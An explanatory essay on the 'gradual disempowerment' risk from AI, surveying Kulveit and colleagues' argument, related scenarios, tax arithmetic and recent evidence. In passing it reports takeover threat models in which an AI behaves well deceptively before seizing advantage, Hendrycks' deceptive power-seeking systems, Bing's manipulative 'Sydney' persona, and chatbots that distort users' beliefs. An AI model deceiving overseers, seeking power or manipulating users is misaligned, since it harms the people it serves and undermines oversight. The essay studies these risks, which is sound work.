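# Gradual disempowerment and what AI transition plans count as success

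## What are gradual disempowerment and a transition plan?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace people in them. It can happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the idea at length and classes it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could have achieved.

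An invented country, based mostly on details in their paper, illustrates what they mean. AI firms pay most of the taxes there, and wages have shrunk so much that taxing them raises little revenue. AI systems assess benefits, manage hospital waiting lists and dispatch the police, and they do it well. No AI system in the country has ever disobeyed anyone. Crime is down, petty corruption has nearly disappeared, and most people live comfortably on public payments. Elections take place on schedule. Politicians still sign the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean.

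Suppose a large majority of voters wants something expensive, such as housing on land that an AI firm wants for data centres. Few of them have jobs, so they can't usefully strike, and a tax boycott would cost the treasury almost nothing. The police use software to predict protests, and they close the square the night before. The minister is sympathetic, but she refuses because she has accurate forecasts that the country will fall behind its rivals if she agrees. Voters remove her at the next election, and her successor refuses for the same reason.

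Kulveit and colleagues describe this condition as one in which people nominally hold sovereignty and even vote, but the decisions that matter are no longer connected to citizens or politicians. They compare it to rentier states, whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue, so they have less reason to listen to the people they would otherwise have to tax.

### Transition plans and success criteria

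Whether that country is a success depends on what people hoped for. A transition plan is a published proposal for how to get from today's AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking) with an acceptable outcome. Its success criterion is the condition that must hold for the transition to have gone well. An author may state the criterion outright or leave readers to infer it from the disasters the plan is meant to prevent.

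If the criterion for success is that no AI system has taken control and nobody has used AI to kill on a large scale, the invented country meets it. Such criteria are probably not rare, since Kulveit and colleagues think that current discussion of AI risk focuses on these two dangers, and that they have motivated most of the technical and policy work on existential risk from AI.

A more ambitious criterion might also require AI systems to be aligned, meaning that each system does what the person or organisation it serves intends. This is a modest standard, since software that collects exactly the tax a finance ministry wants is aligned with the ministry, however unfair the tax. The invented country also meets this criterion.

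Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to institutions. Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, a culture or a state produces what people want. They claim that this alignment is fairly good at present, and that it rests partly on institutions' dependence on people for work, taxes, soldiers or audiences. They do not claim that existing institutions are just or satisfy everyone, and they point out that markets also sustain human trafficking. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, makes a similar judgement in its undated introduction to the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*. It argues that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer despite wars and pollution, so institutions must have served human interests on balance.

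One weakness of this definition is that what people want depends partly on their culture, as Kulveit and colleagues admit in a footnote. If AI systems came to produce most of that culture, people might end up wanting whatever their institutions already supplied, and societal alignment would appear high. They respond that one can still ask how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That seems right, but it means that a survey of satisfied citizens could not settle whether they had lost anything.

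Societal alignment can decline even when each AI system is individually aligned. In the invented country, every system carries out its instructions, but fewer and fewer of those instructions come from anyone ordinary people can influence.

### How much people lose

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. In the economic version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, and people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. Growth figures look very good, but more and more of the output goes into computing infrastructure and other things that serve AI operations. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural version to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now make and share more elaborate traditional art than before but remain marginal within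 the states around them.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and shelter unaffordable even though the economy is enormously rich according to its statistics. People might also live under laws too complex for any of them to understand, with no human officials left who could bend a rule or refuse an order.

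The invented country has reached only relative disempowerment, and it is debatable how bad that is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards never fell below today's, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, which they consider an enormous loss of potential. 80,000 Hours is less sure. It says that some versions could look like a utopia in which benevolent AI systems manage a society of flourishing people, and that humanity might one day decide it is happy to leave the future to AI successors. People could endorse a handoff, the transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, but the fear is that one will happen that nobody quite intended and few would have approved.

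This disagreement is mostly about values, so no forecast will resolve it. But there is one reason to worry about relative disempowerment regardless of how much one values influence for its own sake. If people live well only because institutions that do not need them allow it, their comfort may last, but they have very little bargaining power to protect it if the arrangement changes.

### Takeover, misuse and power concentration

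An AI takeover happens when AI systems seize control against the will of the people responsible for them. In the most discussed version, a system with the wrong goals behaves well for a time, perhaps deceptively, and then moves abruptly to secure a decisive advantage. Kulveit and colleagues write that individuals and institutions could bring about gradual disempowerment simply by following their local incentives, without any deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. The main incentive is competitive pressure, since those who keep people in roles that rivals give to AI lose money, security or status.

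Gradual disempowerment differs from a takeover in that it doesn't require any AI system to work against its overseers. A takeover could also be slow, even lasting twenty years, but it would involve such a system, and a careful engineer could in principle find it. In the invented country, an engineer who inspected every system would find nothing wrong.

Misuse is people using AI deliberately to cause large-scale harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, helps distinguish misuse from gradual disempowerment because it sorts harms by who is accountable for them. Its first question is whether a single identifiable group created the technology. The next three are whether that group expected a large effect on society, whether it expected harm, and whether it intended harm. For misuse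 by criminals or states, the answer to all four is yes. Gradual disempowerment mostly falls under what the paper calls diffusion of responsibility, where no single identifiable group created the technology.

Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way no one had planned and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in and reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible. Their taxonomy also has a category for wilful indifference, in which a company foresees the harm its product will do and carries on for the sake of profit. Some of the steps towards gradual disempowerment could well be of this kind, though no one has to intend harm for it to happen.

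Power concentration is harder to tell apart from gradual disempowerment. A few people gain control over nearly everything, and for everyone else the result may feel much the same. The difference is whether anyone could still change course. Power in the invented country is concentrated if the owners of its AI firms could free the disputed land for housing with a phone call. But if an owner who tried this would lose her company to a less scrupulous competitor, and a president who tried it would lose the country's standing to a rival state, then people in general have been disempowered, including the rich and powerful. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate often focuses on power concentration, and they ask readers to take seriously a world in which a great deal of power effectively passes to AI systems.

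In the early years the two would look almost identical. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the first companies and politicians to rely on AI would succeed, and only later a corporate board might try to overrule its AI systems and watch the share price collapse. Growing inequality of wealth and power in the next few years would therefore be compatible with either outcome, and evidence for one should not be counted as evidence against the other.

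### Earlier versions of the idea

Most of these ideas were in print before 2025. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) divided existential catastrophes into four kinds and called the slow kind "whimpers". In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or all but disappeared. Bostrom put takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence in a separate category, along with rule by a small group that controls one, so the distinctions drawn above are more than twenty years old. However, he placed whimpers in a posthuman future, after our descendants have outgrown present human capacities. He also warned that near-term choices might determine whether a whimper happens.

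In a March 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make institutions very good at pursuing what they can measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what people care about, such as not being robbed. In time, the pursuit of easily measured goals would outweigh human reasoning about where society should go. Christiano presented this as one of the most important problems to expect if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the task of building AI systems that try to do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on that failure.

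Critch and Russell contributed the "production web", a network of fully automated companies that buy from and sell to one another and end up needing nothing from people. Critch had already described it in a March 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. There he varied which jobs companies automate first and how banks respond, to argue that competition leads to the same end in each version. He concluded that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough to stop such a process. The production web is the closest of the earlier statements to the 2025 paper, but its outcome is much more violent. The companies come to pursue objectives at odds with human survival, and they exhaust the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen. In Critch and Russell's published version, the best case is a shutdown followed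 by decades of economic dislocation.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and armies selects among AI systems much as nature selects among organisms, and that selfish systems will tend to win. He suggests that a firm that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law will generally do better than one that tells its AI never to break it. People cede decisions step by step in his account too, but the systems that receive them become deceptive and power-seeking, which makes his scenario closer to a slow takeover.

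In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh then described the slow route to catastrophe in general terms. She contrasted "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller AI-driven harms such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until a further shock brings it down. Her accumulative scenario still ends in a sudden collapse, which never happens in the invented country.

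Kulveit and his co-authors added an account of disempowerment that requires neither a misbehaving AI nor a final crash. They treated the economy, culture and the state together, and argued that all three are now aligned with human interests because they depend on people. Losing this alignment in one, they argued, would hasten its loss in the others. They describe the result as a generalisation of earlier work that studied AI's effects on each system in isolation. Their argument draws on economics, history and political science, and has not been tested by experiment.

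The six authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025. That July it appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. The published version had a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

The original version of "Gradual Disempowerment" states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Yet people have published several plans for reaching superintelligence safely, some of them quite detailed. Could one of those plans meet its own success criterion, with every AI system under control and every would-be terrorist stopped, and still leave people in a country where voters can replace the minister but change nothing else?

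## How could people lose influence while AI systems follow instructions?

Kulveit and colleagues base their answer on six claims. Some describe the world today, some predict how AI will affect it, and some follow only if earlier claims are true.

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. This is an observation, though a disputable one.
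2. People keep institutions in line openly, by voting and buying, and silently, because institutions depend on their labour and thinking. Anyone can observe that both happen. That the silent influence matters more is an inference.
3. If institutions come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want. This is an inference from claim 2. It has practical force only if AI does replace people in most roles, which is a prediction.
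4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The rewards are observable, and the rest is a prediction.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. This is an observation about the past that becomes a prediction when applied to AI.
6. If all three drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive. This is a prediction, and calling the result an existential catastrophe adds a value judgement.

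The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the conclusion but considers the first claim too generous, arguing that institutions often do a terrible job and that societies survive because they have so much surplus to waste. Dictators have also ruled whole nations badly while relying on the population for nearly everything, though they still had to keep enough people alive and working, and prevent revolt. If that is right, dependence on people has only guaranteed a minimum standard of government, sometimes a very low one, and the argument is about losing that minimum.

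thezvi also adds a premise that is missing from the six claims. Owners will increasingly leave their AI systems to act on their own, because owners who insist on approving everything will lose to those who don't. This helps explain how obedient systems and a loss of influence fit together. Suppose a supermarket chain tells an AI system to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. The system chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and closes depots, and it never departs from its instruction. But the managers no longer decide which farms stay in business, and after a few years they may not know enough to take the decision back.

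### Open and silent influence

People use open influence on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies, choosing employers they approve of and giving money to causes. Silent influence doesn't have to be intentional. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas give a customer a reliable supply of coffee, though she has never campaigned for one. They do it mostly for their own gain, because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work.

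Governments also depend on people's cooperation. A police officer may refuse an order she thinks is immoral, and most people pay their taxes without being forced to. This silent influence also strengthens open influence such as voting, because a government that ignored an election today would have to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who stayed in their barracks. Voters in the invented country can rely only on the government's willingness to obey the law.

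Kulveit and colleagues think silent influence is the more important of the two, and that its importance is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That may well explain why people overlook it, but it also means nobody can directly measure how much it contributes.

### The economy

According to Kulveit and colleagues, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. These shares overlap because the first counts the economy by who earns the money and the second by who spends it. On these figures, people do most of the work in the economy and buy most of what it produces.

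AI threatens both people's earnings and their spending, since most people can spend only because they earn. Spending might hold up better, because people who own shares or receive public payments could keep spending without wages.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may break this pattern because it could take over that judgement too, along with nearly any other mental work a displaced person might turn to. They give four reasons why firms would let this happen.

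Competition is the most familiar way this could happen. One wholesaler might have a manager approve every large order while a rival lets an AI system buy whenever prices dip. If the system buys well, the rival can undercut the first firm, which must then copy it or lose customers. The same pressure applies to decisions about investment and supply chains, so firms with strict human oversight might eventually be unable to compete. The strength of this pressure depends on how much oversight hurts a firm's business. Waiting an hour for a signature may ruin a trading firm but make little difference to a shipyard.

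AI workers are also cheap to copy. Training a human accountant takes years, and a firm can't copy her when business picks up. A firm with one good AI accountant can run a thousand more, day and night, for the cost of the computing, and improve them all with a single update. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way. Cheap copying also limits what people can earn. If an AI accountant costs a dollar an hour to run and anybody can start another, a human accountant can't charge much more for the same work.

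Lighter regulation adds to the advantage. A firm that employs people must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), which summarises research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, puts the effective US tax rate on labour above 28.5% and the rate on equipment and software at about 5%. The second rate is low largely because firms can write off such investments quickly.

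The three economists estimated that removing the bias would raise labour's share of income by 1.1 percentage points. A fall from 60% towards zero would be far larger, so unequal taxes could speed up automation but could hardly cause the whole decline. However, the estimate predates AI systems that can do much office work, and the tax gap may matter more when a machine can replace an entire employee.

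The fourth driver, falling investment in human skills, can start before AI can do the job. If students and publishers expect AI to translate better than people ever will, fewer students study languages and publishers stop training junior translators. A few years later skilled translators are scarce, and firms turn to AI partly because they can't find anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Even a mistaken expectation could do damage, since a country that has trained no translators for ten years can't quickly start again.

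None of this has to reduce pay at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. A plausible reason for the rise is that cheap machine work makes the tasks that still require people more valuable. The model illustrates a possibility and doesn't predict dates. Several good years for workers would therefore be compatible with the argument, which makes it hard to refute early on.

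In the relative end state, people still live well, but AI systems make most decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. They also recommend what people should buy, so they influence even the spending people still do.

In the end state, firms stop making many things for people because other customers pay more. The supply chains people need to survive fall into disrepair. Yet virtual-world entertainment and mood-lifting drugs might be almost free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all say in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed and house them.

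Absolute disempowerment requires much stronger assumptions than relative disempowerment. The relative kind only requires AI to take over most work and most decisions, while the absolute kind also requires public payments to fail, or to be too small for people to compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways this could happen, but they don't show that it is likely.

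### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They study it much as a biologist studies a population. Some ideas spread because they benefit the people who adopt them, as recipes and currency did. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by coercion.

Even harmful ideas used to need people who were alive and well enough to spread them. A sect that forbids its members to eat soon dies out. A less extreme creed can last longer, but if it weakens a community badly enough, the community loses out to its neighbours and the creed disappears with it. This limit prevented only the most destructive ideas from lasting, and ideologies have still led people to commit genocide.

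Ideas have relied on people to spread them, but AI systems could take over that role. One system could write a conspiracy theory, another could choose which posts people see, and a third could summarise the most popular posts for anyone who asked for the news. If AI systems also made up much of the audience, an idea could thrive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this would favour ideas that AI systems easily understand and pass on, or that benefit AI systems. None of these systems would have to disobey anyone, since the one that chooses the posts, for example, may be following an instruction to keep users on the site.

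Their early example is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. Developers now usually modify their public models to prevent this.

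Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little actual harm, and they treat it as an early case of a cultural pattern that persists because machines reproduce it easily. Sydney is modest evidence for such a large claim, because much of the spread came from people who found it fascinating, and the developers' changes suggest that people could still suppress the pattern when they wanted to.

People have their own reasons for letting AI into culture. AI companions offer something like unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from others. AI tutors and therapists can serve far more people than human ones. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems, anyone who avoids those systems misses more. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that people might eventually need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they already need lawyers to deal with the courts.

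Speed would be a problem even if human tastes still determined which ideas succeeded. A campaign team might test a dozen slogans during an election, while an AI system could test thousands in a day and keep the ones that make people angriest. Kulveit and colleagues expect such searches to find psychological weaknesses and extreme ideologies faster than people could. Customs that took centuries to balance competing interests could disappear before anyone understood their purpose.

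Societies learn to protect themselves from manipulation, as when people slowly became wary of mass spam emails and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of awareness a cultural antibody. If new forms of manipulation appeared every week, people might never catch up. But AI could also help them, for example by warning that a message is manipulative. It is unclear whether AI would help manipulators or their targets more.

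After relative disempowerment, people would have AI coworkers, advisers and romantic partners, and AI systems would make most of what they read and watch. Human artists would work in niche markets or direct AI systems, and some would adapt their work to AI audiences, as video makers already adapt theirs to recommendation algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues say this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would find it much harder to change the culture if it became harmful.

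Under absolute disempowerment, culture could change too fast for people to understand or benefit from it. Networks of AI systems could also use people as a resource in ideological battles that those people barely understand. An ideology hostile to humanity could then last indefinitely, because it would no longer need people to sustain it.

### Taxes and the state's need for citizens

Governments have several reasons to hand work to AI. They fear that rival states will gain a military or economic lead, and AI officials can work around the clock at lower long-term cost. AI officials also don't take bribes, build up a personal following or resign on principle. Officials who won't resign on principle will appeal most to the rulers whom citizens most need to restrain, but rulers gain this advantage only if the AI systems do what they're asked.

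The historical argument that rulers depended on their people draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly. In the political-science blog Duck of Minerva's summary of his account, rulers preparing for war needed men, arms, supplies or money, and the people who had them were reluctant to give them up without "strong pressure or compensation". Political rights were often part of the compensation. For example, English kings unintentionally created a powerful parliament by making concessions to barons, and later to clergy, gentry and merchants, while persuading them to pay for wars.

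Kulveit and colleagues apply this account to modern states, arguing that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to provide schooling and extend political rights. They also suggest that investment in education and the rule of law helped autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations.

The history is more complicated. In much of Europe and Latin America, most children were in primary school before democracy arrived, and some governments seem to have expanded schooling after violent revolts in order to control people. A government that fears its people also depends on them, but in a different way from one that needs their skills. And in Tilly's account, rulers can use pressure as well as compensation, so a ruler who can apply enough pressure may not need to offer any rights.

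Governments still depend heavily on people for revenue. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) shows that individual income and payroll taxes raised about $4.4 trillion in 2025, or 84% of federal revenue. Corporate income tax raised less than 9%. Individual income tax also covers investment income, so the share that comes from work is somewhat below 84%.

To illustrate how this could change, suppose a state's economy produces 100 units of income a year. The state taxes income from labour at 28.5% and income from capital at 5%. These are roughly the US rates Brookings reported, although the 5% rate applies only to equipment and software. Labour's share of income then falls from 60% to 10%, while total income stays at 100.

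| | Labour receives 60 | Labour receives 10, tax rates stay the same | Labour receives 10, state raises capital tax to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 17.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Tax from capital | 2.0 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Total revenue | 19.1 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| Labour's part of revenue | 90% | 39% | 15% |

If the state keeps its tax rates unchanged, it loses more than 60% of its revenue. It can recover all the lost revenue by taxing capital at 18%, below the 22% that Acemoglu and his co-authors considered ideal.

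The budget is then safe, but the government has less reason to look after people. Suppose a health programme costs 1 unit and raises wages by 10%. In the original economy, it adds 6 units of wages and 1.7 units of tax, so it pays for itself. After the change, it adds 1 unit of wages and less than 0.3 units of tax, so the government loses money on it.

Or suppose the government ignores its citizens until they are so angry that a fifth of all work stops for a year. In the original economy, the stoppage costs the treasury 3.4 units in wage tax, or 18% of its revenue, and idle machines make the loss larger. After the change, the same stoppage costs 0.6 units, or 3%, and most of the machines keep running.

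*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that such worries are overstated. It calculates that US tax revenue would fall below its starting level only if labour's share dropped from 57% to about 21% within ten years, because economic growth would make up for smaller declines. It considers a drop that large close to implausible.

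The calculation implies growth of more than 4% a year, while CBO expects about 1.8% after inflation, so rising prices probably account for much of the extra revenue. The bigger problem is that ITIF asks whether the treasury would run short of money, while Kulveit and colleagues would be just as worried about a treasury full of money from AI companies.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how governments could keep raising money. Revenue from a labour tax, as a share of output, is the tax rate multiplied by labour's share, so as capital's share approaches 100%, even the most lucrative labour tax raises almost nothing. In the illustration, a state that took all wages would collect only 10 units.

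Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. Later, AI systems might absorb more and more resources without producing anything for people to consume, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%.

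Such taxes could keep a government solvent, but they wouldn't make it depend on people again. If most people lived on public payments, a consumption tax would mostly collect money that the government had just handed out. Taxing AI capital would help people only if whoever set the tax still cared about their welfare. A model of the best possible tax assumes this, but it may not be true once people have lost influence.

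thezvi doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and thinks people's leverage comes from what they can do about mistreatment, such as striking or rebelling. The US budget gives some support to this doubt. CBO reports that the federal government spent $1,575 billion on Social Security in 2025, more than a fifth of its outlays, and most of that went to people who had retired. Voters can evidently command a lot of money without working for it. However, those pensioners share a country with workers who expect to retire one day and whom the government can't afford to anger. Nobody knows whether an entire population could be equally idle and equally influential.

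### The comparison with oil-funded states

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test. Their governments have less need to tax their citizens, and they can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their case on a comparison between AI and oil as sources of government revenue. They argue that governments provide schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens yield more tax. A government funded by oil gets little return from such investments, and one funded by AI would get even less, because oil eventually runs out and needs workers to extract it, whereas AI could keep improving and replace the workers too. Drago and Laine expect people to control the AI-rich companies and states, at least for a while, so their scenario is closer to power concentration than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*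 is.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho also explores how human-level AI could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that earlier studies covered fairly short periods and did not properly account for lasting differences between countries. Bad government might also make a country dependent on oil by holding back its other industries.

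Haber and Menaldo studied natural resource wealth from 1800 to 2006, using statistical models that control for fixed differences between countries. They found no evidence for the resource curse, according to a response by Andersen and Ross. But *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum in particular makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption.

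Even if Ross is right that oil helps dictatorships last longer, it doesn't follow that oil makes democracies decay. Drago and Laine cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already relatively democratic avoided this harm. Norway is their main example. This suggests that strong democracies might cope quite well with income from AI, although few countries are as well governed as Norway was.

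The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger. Oil states are reasonable evidence about governments that don't need taxpayers, but every oil-funded government has still needed human soldiers, police and officials. AI could replace them as well, so oil states provide little evidence about governments that need hardly anyone.

### Security forces and law

Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, and if the government does too much harm to the communities they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Everyone else can protest and, as a last resort, revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these restraints on government through wider surveillance, autonomous military units and software that predicts unrest early enough to stop it.

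Drago and Laine quote a comparison that suggests how much the threat of revolt can matter. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar natural resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109 over the same period.

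Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face credible threats of revolt. A comparison of two countries can't prove this, but it would mean that a government that doesn't need people's taxes can still treat them well if it fears them. thezvi similarly thinks the six claims include too little about people's ability to rebel. If so, automated security forces would be a greater danger than the change in taxation, because they would obey orders to put down a revolt.

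The legal system also depends on human judgement. People write the laws and interpret them, and officials have some discretion in applying them. A benefits officer may accept a form that arrives a day late because she can see that the applicant is ill. An AI system instructed to enforce the deadline would reject the form. Such consistency has advantages, since discretion also lets officials favour their friends. But if AI systems also drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need AI help just to assert their rights.

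The invented country with the replaceable minister illustrates the relative end state for a government. Its oversight boards could stay in place, but they would need more AI systems to help them review what the first ones had done. Its government could also withdraw civil liberties with little harm to itself, because it would no longer need much from the people it angered.

In the more extreme end state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the government does withdraw those liberties. It puts its own survival first and treats citizens as a potential threat. Officials may regard human judgement as a source of error or a security risk, and remove people from one critical process after another. A government that no longer needed people wouldn't inevitably do this. It would have less reason to serve them, but it would still need some reason to harm them, such as wanting the land they lived on.

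## What evidence is there that this is happening or would continue?

Institutions can stop needing people only if something else does the work, so the argument depends first on whether AI is replacing people. It also depends on whether people lose influence when that happens, and whether they would keep losing it until they had very little left. Official statistics give some information about replacement. Research on influence mostly concerns individual chatbot users. Nobody has data on whether the process would go that far, so that dispute relies largely on historical comparisons.

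### Is AI replacing people?

If businesses were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, workers' pay should be a shrinking share of the value businesses produce, and in the United States it is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau divides workers' compensation by the value of the sector's output, so the figure doesn't depend on AI companies' claims about themselves. The labour share index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which would take the share to about 52.4% if the bureau hasn't revised its earlier figure.

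But the decline began long before chatbots could replace office workers. Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* gives the share in early 2000 as 63.9%, and the index implies that it was around 56% in 2017. So roughly eight of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were lost by 2017. The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as globalisation and weaker organised labour.

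The share has fallen faster recently. FRED shows a drop of 1.8%, or about one percentage point, in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of less than half a point a year since 2000. But other figures in the bureau's release look quite ordinary. Total hours worked rose 0.2% over that year, so businesses weren't using less human work overall. Output per hour rose 2.2%, almost exactly the average rate since 1947. Hourly pay fell 0.1% after inflation, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8%. AI may have contributed to this, but companies can also increase profits by raising prices or holding down pay.

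The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues quote covers the whole of US GDP, so these business-sector figures don't show a fall from it. They do cast some doubt on the claim that labour's share has been "remarkably stable" for over a century, because it has declined a good deal in the business sector with little contribution from AI.

National totals of hours worked could also hide replacement in particular jobs. If an illustrator loses her commissions and works the same hours in a warehouse instead, the total doesn't change.

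There is even less evidence outside the economy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the growing share of social media posts that AI writes, and reports that political campaigns use AI to hold text conversations with voters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mentions an analysis of parliamentary language suggesting that some British MPs use chatbots to write speeches. It also cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how often ChatGPT replaces people, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may still go to the doctor.

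### What happens to individual users

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, tries to measure whether using an AI assistant weakens people's control over their own lives. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant in the study.

On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell her that the land is degraded scrub. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks, and she submits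 it because she is short of time.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her illness. That control creates the potential for harm even if the doctor does nothing wrong.

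The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using AI to read them while protecting users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical requests, or in which users showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it and personal vulnerability. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, Opus checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

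| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

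The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on healthcare or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if these rates applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

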